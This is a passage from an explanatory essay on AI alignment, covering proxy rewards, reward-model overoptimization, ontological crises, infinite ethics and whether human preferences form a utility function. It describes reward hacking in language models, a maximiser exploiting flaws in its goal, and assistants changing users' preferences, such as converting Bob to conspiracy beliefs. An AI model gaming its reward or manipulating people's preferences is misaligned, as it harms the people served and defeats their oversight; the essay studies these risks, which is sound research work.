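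This result depends on the proxy being fixed. If the human keeps updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, and the robot works slowly and wastes nothing, each step can be an improvement. If the robot can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, the process converges on the best state. But the robot must not interfere with the updates, and it will have difficulty holding attributes constant if nobody has told it what they are.

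Skalse and colleagues studied proxies in general, not just incomplete ones, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if an agent can never raise its expected proxy reward by switching to a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) with a lower expected true reward. They proved that no proxy meets this standard across all policies, apart from trivial cases such as a proxy that rates every policy the same. The result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. Unhackable proxies can exist if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, and the paper gives the exact conditions. The standard is strict, since a proxy fails if it ranks even two policies in the wrong order, however harmless the mistake. The theorem also does not measure how much true reward an agent would lose by following the proxy.

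A proxy may also include something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine whose proxy attaches a small reward to a step on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long stretch with little. The machine stays at the intermediate step because collecting the small reward every time gives a higher average. The reassuring calculation for U + W does not cover this case, because it limits W over the whole outcome, and a mistake that is tiny at each moment can add up.

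### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a goal must reveal about human preferences before a very capable machine can safely maximise it. They compare the goal with pursuing a random one. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between those two levels. Their bound on the information in a safe goal is

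bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the level a random goal would achieve, and it grows as that level approaches zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a random goal achieves about 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and a safe goal needs at least 2.3 million bits.

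That is less than a third of a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be astronomically larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designer may need to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the agent cannot reach the first ones. Nobody has measured these quantities. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version allows a machine to generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People and neural networks generalise more flexibly, so the theorem may greatly overstate how much information they need.

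Encouragingly, the same model implies that even with very little information about human preferences, there is a proxy that improves on doing nothing if the machine pursues it gently enough.

### Measurements in language models

Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising a proxy too strongly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could measure the true score without the expense of human ratings. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgments and optimised language models against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

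For reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly adjusts itself to earn more reward, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. With natural logarithms, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), so the peak comes at about 37% of the second distance. Larger language models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. Penalising movement away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

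Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used GPT-4's judgments as the true score and found that the formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Models can exploit such training by giving longer answers, but correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly took the proxy as given and did not ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a particular set of preference data.

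These curves have the same shape as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, with early gains followed by losses. But the gold model and GPT-4 are themselves proxies for human judgment, and a worse chatbot answer is a far less serious loss than a worthless future.

### Whether training would leave a value out

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument. She observed that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, so they are little guide to the effect of smaller errors. Human faces could also be called fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A machine that learns values from plenty of examples might likewise get all of them roughly right.

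This is a good objection to the picture of a programmer forgetting an item on a list, but it is weaker against a maximiser. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser would search for the image that scores highest as a face, and that search can find a strange pattern that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Gao's experiments showed a milder version of this in language models. Training data also contain many more examples of noses than of how to treat new kinds of minds or divide a galaxy, so a learned goal could still be badly wrong on those questions.

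Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* favours safe instruction-followers over hard maximisers. It argues that a machine with imperfect values will not necessarily try to take control, because whether it tries also depends on its chances of success and on how much it can get by cooperating. But these considerations offer no protection against a superintelligence that already has control and maximises a flawed function.

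*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that great futures are hard to reach even without a hostile machine. It claims that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value of the best achievable one, which it calls eutopia. Many others would fall far short, even with marvellous technology and an abundance of things people care about. The essay measures value with gambles, as in the example of the traveller choosing between cities. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the certainty of that other future.

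Forethought's case relies partly on the idea that the value of a future is a product of many factors, so that one serious moral mistake can waste most of it. Suppose four independent factors each take a random score between 0 and 1. Their average exceeds 0.5 half the time, but their product exceeds 0.5 only about 0.6% of the time.

A future that falls far short of eutopia could still be worth having. One with a tenth of the best achievable value might have no poverty or disease, and most people alive today might gladly accept it. So even if Forethought's argument is correct, a slightly flawed goal could produce a future that humans would want, though not the best possible one.

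Forethought's *Better Futures* series compares the value of ensuring humanity's survival with the value of improving the future if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future after survival is 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. The 10% is an assumption, and someone who thinks values average out would probably choose a much higher figure.

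## Whether a goal keeps its meaning when the machine's picture of the world changes

Suppose designers managed to list every human value and weight each one correctly. The list would refer to things such as people, pain and friendship. A superintelligence that learned more about the world might come to describe it in terms that include none of these, and would then have to work out what its goal applied to.

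In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and to get more of them to church. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. If it is certain of this, every possible future contains zero saved souls, so its utility function ranks no action above any other. If it still gives souls a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, that chance will decide everything it does, because nothing else affects its score. Tegmark thinks a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life might also turn out to be undefined.

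### Goals in the language of physics

Tegmark argues that stating the goal in physical terms from the start, to avoid this problem, leads to a different one. A chess program can have an exact goal because a game has a limited setting and an end, but a superintelligence's goal would cover the whole future of the universe. If everything is an arrangement of particles, an exact goal would have to specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement reached earlier would usually not last.

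The utility function would also have to score every possible arrangement, of which there are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The vast majority contain no stars, planets or people. Humans have no experience of such worlds and no obvious way to rate them. Words such as "good", "happy" and "meaningful" come from the evolutionary history of one species, so Tegmark sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously.

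It probably could define some other quantities exactly, but they make poor goals:

- Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, is highest in a uniform universe where nothing changes.
- The universe's computing capacity could grow without any people in it.
- The share of all matter that belongs to one organism could be maximal in a universe packed with *E. coli*, or with humans.
- The total amount of consciousness, if a physical theory of it is correct, could be greater with ten billion people in unbearable pain than with nine billion happy ones.

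Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet identified a final goal that is both definable and desirable. He adds that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. A machine with a well-defined goal could therefore probably achieve it better by eliminating us and using our matter for something else.

The argument is strong against simple physical goals, but it doesn't rule out complicated ones. Tegmark's own list includes the share of matter in the form of humans, and physics has no ready definition of a human. If a machine could pick out the arrangements of particles that are humans, it might also pick out those that are healthy or free humans, though that would be harder. A goal stated in physical terms could also lose its meaning, since a later theory may replace particles with something else.

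### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the general problem its name. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model and the new one does not define the things its goal refers to. His example is a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no atoms as basic objects, so the machine can no longer calculate how well it is doing.

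Designers could keep a goal from losing its meaning when the machine's picture of the world changes by defining it over sensor readings, which keep the same form. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about changes in the world, and a machine whose goal is only to get certain readings may tamper with its sensors.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. For each state of the new model, the machine works out the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of its old counterparts o, weighted by those probabilities:

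U_new(s) = Σ P(o given s) × U_old(o)

The machine finds the probabilities by looking for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. If it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match after translation. The machine adjusts the translations to minimize the total mismatch.

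De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four positions, and its utility function gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to the rest. The agent can move left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then replaced with one that has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new centre position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. If the four old positions had instead had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would give the new centre position about 1.5.

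De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. It also produces a translation whether or not a good one exists. For the machine that saves souls, the method would find the states in the new model that behave most like the old states with saved souls in them, without checking whether a believer would care about them.

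### Making diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems much easier to define than friendliness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build a machine that represents the world as indivisible atoms and labels each carbon atom with the number 6. Its utility function counts the atoms labeled 6 that are bonded to exactly four other atoms labeled 6.

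The machine then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. If it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, it has to explain the results within such a world. The simplest explanation may be that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside the simulation. Its actions would be hard to predict, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe, because in effect it values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms, and our universe has none.

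A sensible person would instead decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the general rule that when something a person values turns out to consist of something else, the person should by default value that other thing in the same way. Under this rule, someone who valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles should value that motion, rather than decide that warmth does not exist.

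Consistency alone cannot justify the rule. An agent that stops valuing warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, so Arbital presents the rule as a recommendation about what to value, to be judged by whether it appeals to people who are still undecided. The rule is also hard to apply when one old concept covers several new things. If people had always valued the heat of fires and the heat of chili peppers as a single kind of warmth, they could not learn from physics whether to keep valuing both.

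Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the old definition of diamond doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. Once we think of minds as made of parts, we find animals with only some of the parts. Any new definition of "person" in terms of brain regions or abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, so whoever translates the goal into those terms has to make moral decisions.

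Asking the programmers about difficult cases would help, but the machine needs a concept of a programmer to do that, and this concept may need translating too. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole problem comes from writing the goal by hand into a fixed model. A machine that learned from experience what a programmer is could update the concept by the same process when its model of physics changed. This is a good answer for ordinary objects, which still look and behave as they did. It is less helpful with chimpanzees, because better predictions would not determine how much the machine should care about them.

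### What people's values refer to

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that a similar difficulty arises even if the machine's picture of the world never changes, because the person it serves has a different picture. He claimed that human values are mostly about the latent variables in people's own models of the world, rather than their raw observations. A latent variable is something a model infers without observing it directly. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy sees only a smile and infers the happiness, but she cares whether that inference is true.

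A machine that tries to learn these values by showing people pictures of possible worlds can learn the wrong ones. In Wentworth's example, some of the worlds contain a genocide, but few of the pictures show it. People give low rankings to the worlds where they notice mass graves and rank the others as if nothing had happened. The machine infers that people want genocides kept out of the news.

The machine could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they cannot predict all the effects. Some actions may not even fit into their picture of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching what people do is not enough either, because a person may care about strangers whose lives she will never affect, and nothing she does will show how much.

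Some of the things people value may not exist. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, a machine can either use his model of the world and make bad predictions, or use a better model that contains no ghosts to help. Wentworth thinks human values generally pose this dilemma. But he also thinks many human concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that an alien or a machine would recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

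In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a condition under which an agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's terms. In their model, two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which accounts for the whole connection between the two sets. The first agent's variable is certain to be a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's variable is, if and only if the first agent's variable can be worked out from either set of observations alone.

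Temperature meets this condition. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either part, and once we know it, the details of one part give no further information about the other. The condition is necessary because the second agent might use one set of observations as its variable, and the first agent's concept would then translate only if that set were enough to determine it.

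The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that concepts often converge in practice. Children learn new words from a few examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But variables that meet the conditions do not always exist, and it is unclear whether dignity or friendship would meet them even roughly.

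### Infinite worlds

A machine might also discover that the universe is infinite, which would be a problem for any goal that adds up value across the world. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, notes that recent cosmological evidence makes an infinite universe likely. Such a universe would probably contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. If each happy life counts as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, the total is undefined because it depends on the order in which we add them. Alternating happy and unhappy lives keeps the running total between 0 and 1, but adding two happy lives for every unhappy one makes it grow forever, even though both methods eventually count every life. An agent that can help or harm only finitely many people cannot change the total, so preventing a holocaust ranks no higher than causing one. Even a small probability that the universe is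 infinite makes expected utility undefined.

Bostrom examined many repairs and found serious problems in all of them. One is to compare worlds over larger and larger regions. If two of every three guests are happy in one infinite hotel, and only one of every three is happy in another, the first seems better. But the guests of the second could produce the same pattern by swapping rooms, without anyone becoming happier. The method also gives only a ranking of worlds, which is not enough to calculate expected utility.

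In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives infinite sums more precise values using hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. In this system 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Adding 7 to one term of a sum raises the total by exactly 7, so finite acts make a difference again. But some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing the numbers. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, and no finite description can fully specify the choice. Ord treats it as indeterminate whether this sum is positive.

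Gaps in a goal's ranking of outcomes may be unavoidable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) cites results by the economists William Zame and Luc Lauwers showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of infinite outcomes either leaves some pairs unranked or has no finite description. Designers can only install a goal that has a finite description, so under those assumptions it would leave some pairs of infinite worlds unranked. How much this matters depends on whether the machine ever has to choose between worlds that its goal leaves unranked.

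### Extending concepts as people do

People cope with changes in their picture of the world all the time. They still enjoyed sunsets after learning that the Earth moves round the Sun. De Blanc suggested studying how humans reinterpret their values, in the hope that machines could do the same.

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes extending concepts to new cases as one of the main tasks of philosophy. Philosophers propose a principle behind a concept that people apply confidently to familiar cases, then test the principle on unusual ones. They adjust the principle, or their judgments about the cases, until the two fit together. A machine could extend the concepts in its goal in the same way, so its designers would not have to define every term in advance.

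Carlsmith asks whether a machine could extend its concepts to a new picture of the world as humans would endorse on reflection, and whether it would. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to, since a superintelligence would know better than we do how humans extend their concepts. He worries more about whether they would be disposed to. There may be no objectively correct way to decide whether experiments on pigs are acceptable, for instance, or whether a concept still applies after a scientific theory changes. People might still care that a machine answered such questions in their way, and a machine that reasoned impeccably in some other way could reach conclusions they would reject.

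His main example is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if machines systematically manipulated people, but nobody has a precise account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. A superintelligence would constantly face new cases, some of them too complicated to explain to anyone. Asking people might not help, because the superintelligence could foresee that different wordings of the question would get opposite answers, and it would already have to know what counts as manipulation to choose between them.

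Carlsmith does not think every concept needs this much care. A machine that tries to be honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, has less reason to seek out strange borderline cases. Borderline cases may also matter less. For example, someone who values life need not care much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. As in his November 2025 essay, he favours machines that follow instructions, and he suggests they could help with the harder philosophy later.

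Training a machine to extend concepts well is difficult because ethics provides no experimental results to check the machine's conclusions against. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of human reasoning and observing in contained settings how they revise their views. One commenter on the essay replies that human evaluations may not withstand a superhuman system optimising for approval. The commenter also points out that people disagree so much about philosophy that a lot of it must be wrong. Designers would then have to impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of human traditions, mistakes included. Carlsmith accepts that people might extend the same concept differently, and he compares the question of whose philosophy a machine should follow to that of whose values it should have.

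## Whether a person's preferences form a utility function

Designers who cannot list every human value, or define every concept on the list, might instead tell a machine to satisfy people's preferences. A machine that maximises utility can do this only if some utility function matches those preferences, and even a single person's preferences may not form one.

### Preferences and other targets

A preference ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the word can mean a disposition to choose an option, a greater liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. A smoker may choose a cigarette and enjoy it while judging that it would be better not to smoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain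 choices, rather than the choices themselves.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a machine could serve:

- Instructions: what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: what the person means it to do.
- Revealed preferences: what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
- Informed preferences: what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
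- Interests: what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: what the machine morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

All six can differ in a single case. Suppose a gambler tells a machine to bet his savings on horse number 3. He means the favourite, which is number 4. His past bets show a preference for outsiders, and if he knew that number 6 was the fittest horse, he would back that one. It is in his interest to keep the money, and he may have a moral duty to spend it on his children.

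Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, for example because of addiction. Some want to control what others do in private, or to see them suffer. Someone who has had few opportunities may also want little because he has learned not to hope for more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt himself or others. Interests are also insufficient, because stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel favours principles based on people's moral beliefs, though someone must then decide which principles to use and whose beliefs to base them on.

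Even if people's preferences are worth satisfying, a machine can maximise them only if they are consistent enough to meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Continuity causes little trouble in practice, but people violate completeness, transitivity and independence.

### Independence

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates expected utility theory. Each row of the table is a gamble, and the columns give its prize for each range of random draws.

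| Gamble | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| 2A | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B because it guarantees them a million dollars. They also choose 2B over 2A, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. As *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains, the two choices differ only in the 89% column, where the prize does not depend on which gamble the person picks. Independence therefore requires choosing A both times or B both times.

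We can check this by setting the utility of winning nothing at 0. Choosing 1A means that

U($1m) > 0.89 × U($1m) + 0.10 × U($5m), so 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m)

and choosing 2B means that

0.10 × U($5m) > 0.11 × U($1m)

No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so this person does not maximise the expected value of any utility function over these prizes. She can still rank outcomes that are certain, and some rival theories fit her choices by giving extra weight to unlikely bad results.

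A defender of expected utility might instead describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million could be worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. This makes the choices consistent, but a designer still has to decide whether the person's aversion to regret is one of her values or a mistake to correct. If the outcomes were a decent future for humanity, a much better one and extinction, a machine that treated her caution as a mistake might accept a 1% risk of extinction that she would have refused.

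### Transitivity

The Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function can represent these preferences, even for choices without risk, because it would have to give onions a higher number than the one it gives onions. Because the preferences are intransitive, this person could also pay a penny to trade around the circle and end up with the original slice.

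Arbital notes that experimenters can produce such cycles by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Cycles can also come from a sensible-looking rule. Suppose someone judges pizzas by taste, health and price, and picks whichever topping wins on two of the three. His rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Taste: onions, pineapple, mushrooms.
- Health: pineapple, mushrooms, onions.
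- Price: mushrooms, onions, pineapple.

A person might judge foods by taste, price and health, and prefer whichever of two foods wins on more of these standards. Onions beat pineapple on taste and price, pineapple beats mushrooms on taste and health, and mushrooms beat onions on health and price. A utility function can represent the person's ranking on each standard, but none can represent their overall preferences, because those form a cycle.

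The lost penny gives him a reason to break the cycle, but no reason to choose one of the six consistent rankings of the three toppings over another.

*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person with two rankings instead of one. The first contains only comparisons that the person finds easy, so it has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. The second covers every pair because it records what the person picks when forced to choose, but it may contain cycles. A designer who uses forced choices to fill the gaps in someone's clear judgments may therefore make the combined ranking inconsistent.

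### Completeness

Suppose a woman is choosing between a career as a professor and one in banking, and neither seems better to her. If she valued them exactly equally, a slightly higher salary in banking would make her prefer banking. Yet she may prefer the better-paid banking job to the original one and still not prefer it to being a professor. Then the careers were not equal, and she has no ranking between them. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have developed versions of it. Chang thinks such careers may be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

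A sceptic can reply that one career is better by her own standards, but she does not know which. A small pay rise would not resolve much of that uncertainty, so her hesitation would make sense. This is hard to rule out, but it doesn't help a designer much, because the machine would have to discover a preference she cannot find herself.

Philosophers often explain such gaps by saying that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers use the word when people can rank things but cannot say how much better one is than another, while others, including Raz, reserve it for cases where even a ranking is impossible. A utility function for choices under risk needs both a ranking of the options and a measure of how much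 better one is than another.

People can still make some choices between incommensurable values. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* borrows an example from Chang about justice and mercy. Even if the two values have no common measure, a state policy of proportional punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

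If someone's preferences are incomplete but otherwise consistent, they correspond to a set of utility functions. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, given a suitable form of continuity, at least one utility function agrees with every preference such a person has. Usually many do, and they differ in how they rank the options the person has left unranked. Suppose the professorship scores 2 for money and 6 for freedom, the banking job 6 and 2, and the better-paid banking job 7 and 2. The woman thinks that money deserves between a quarter and three quarters of the weight, and freedom the rest. The better-paid banking job beats the original at every weight in that range. But if money gets a quarter of the weight, the professorship beats the better-paid banking job by 5 to 3.25, and if money gets three quarters, the better-paid banking job wins by 5.75 to 3.

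A machine can safely reject an option that every function in the set ranks below another available option. To maximise, it has to pick one function, which will rank options that the woman has not ranked herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a machine would steer people into particular careers or forms of society before those people had formed any preference among them.

### Preferences that change

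Someone whose preferences are complete and consistent today might have different ones next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could follow either instruction, but if its goal is her future satisfaction, it also has a reason to change what she wants. Soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than nagging her about her diet. She would end up content, though the change might have horrified her earlier self.

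Their model gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind, and the machine's actions can change that state. In one example, Bob does not want the machine to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once the machine shows him some, he becomes a believer who always wants more. If each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one scores 100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so the machine converts him.

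Counting only Bob's initial judgment would protect him unless he started out as a believer. In that case, the machine would keep him a believer and pull him back if he drifted away. This standard can also lead the machine to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

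Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The machine may convert people, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is allowed if the person approves afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early preferences may become permanent |
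| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the machine | The machine cannot help them develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the machine does not alter their development | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later effects | Clickbait may still pay, and the machine is less capable |
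| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers must justify their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often only inaction is allowed |

ParetoUD is their own proposal. It requires the machine's policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reachable state of mind θ

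Among the policies that pass, the machine chooses one that cannot be made better for some states of mind without becoming worse for others. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. The test would be even stricter for a superintelligence, which could probably produce many more states of mind, each with a veto.

The rewards alone cannot settle whether to judge an influence by Bob's preferences before or after it, because the same rewards can describe a good influence as well as a bad one. Suppose Bob despises opera and never wants to be taken to one, but would love it after a single visit. Many people would think the visit was good for him, although the rewards are the same as in the conspiracy case. To distinguish the two cases, a designer needs a view about which influences are legitimate, which cannot be derived from Bob's preferences.

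### The case against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace many of these difficulties to what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which they divide into four theses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the thesis that people behave roughly as if they maximised a utility function. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. To call something healthy, funny or beautiful is both to describe it and to evaluate it, whereas a preference only ranks one option above another. If we know that someone prefers one film to another but not why, we cannot tell what she would think of a third. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then act. Where people cannot weigh the results, the model includes no preference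 between the options.

They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility. The usual argument that they must is that others can exploit anyone who does not. The woman choosing a career might swap the better-paid banking job for the professorship, then swap that for the original banking job, and so lose salary for nothing. But she can prevent this by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down, a rule they take from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They add that exact maximisation is computationally infeasible for many utility functions, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are worth having.

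The third thesis is that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against cost. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would acknowledge that some options are hard to compare and leave those choices to the person. It would let her values change without manipulating her, and it might refuse to harm others on her behalf.

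Under the preferentist thesis, machines that serve many people should maximise everyone's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour many different systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on.

Their critique is a stronger objection to treating preferences as the foundation of value than to using utility functions. A designer could accept that preferences come from values and write a function that scores the values directly, but would still have to settle trade-offs that people leave open. They recommend building many systems with limited roles, which avoids the question of what a superintelligence in charge of the future should maximise. That may be wise, but someone would still have to define terms such as "manipulate" precisely, because standards for a good assistant depend on them.

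Much of the field relies on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training models with human feedback, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central concern. Of those 94, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles.

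The selection of papers probably raises the figure for preferences, because work that cites research on learning from human preferences is likely to use preferences too. The readers who classified the papers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 86% on whether it used preferences or principles. They also found that 53% of the papers treated values as unchanging, but this finding is much weaker because they agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

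### Helping people without repairing their preferences

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* calls for procedures to make inconsistent preferences consistent, partly because a machine that learns preferences from a less coherent being might need to correct them. Arbital holds that we can help people without doing this first. Someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings could be given the one he would pick when offered all three, or the one he would enjoy most. We could also let him choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, or work out what he would ask for if he knew his preferences were circular. Refusing to feed him until he became consistent would be less helpful, and so would giving him our own favourite topping.

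This is a good answer when every reasonable way of making someone's preferences consistent gives the same result. The man prefers any of his three toppings to poison, and people with inconsistent views about the ideal society can still clearly prefer survival to extinction. A machine does not need a complete utility function to act on such preferences.

The answer is less useful for choosing among the futures that remain. Arbital's methods may select different toppings, since the one he would pick may not be the one he would enjoy most. That hardly matters with pizza, because he can order another tomorrow. But if a superintelligence used the same methods to choose a future, they might select different civilisations, and the choice could be permanent. Nobody could compare all possible futures at once, and whoever drew up a shortlist would influence the result.

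Letting people choose for themselves would leave more of the future open. But even a superintelligence that only kept people safe would affect the lives in which they formed their preferences, so it would need some standard for acceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences, and are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can too. But human helpers have limited power over the people they help, who can usually object or go elsewhere.

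## Whether a machine can learn human values instead of being told them

People who help someone usually infer what she wants from what she does and says, rather than working from a complete list of her preferences. If a machine could do this well enough, its designers would only have to specify how it should learn human values instead of writing out the values themselves.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

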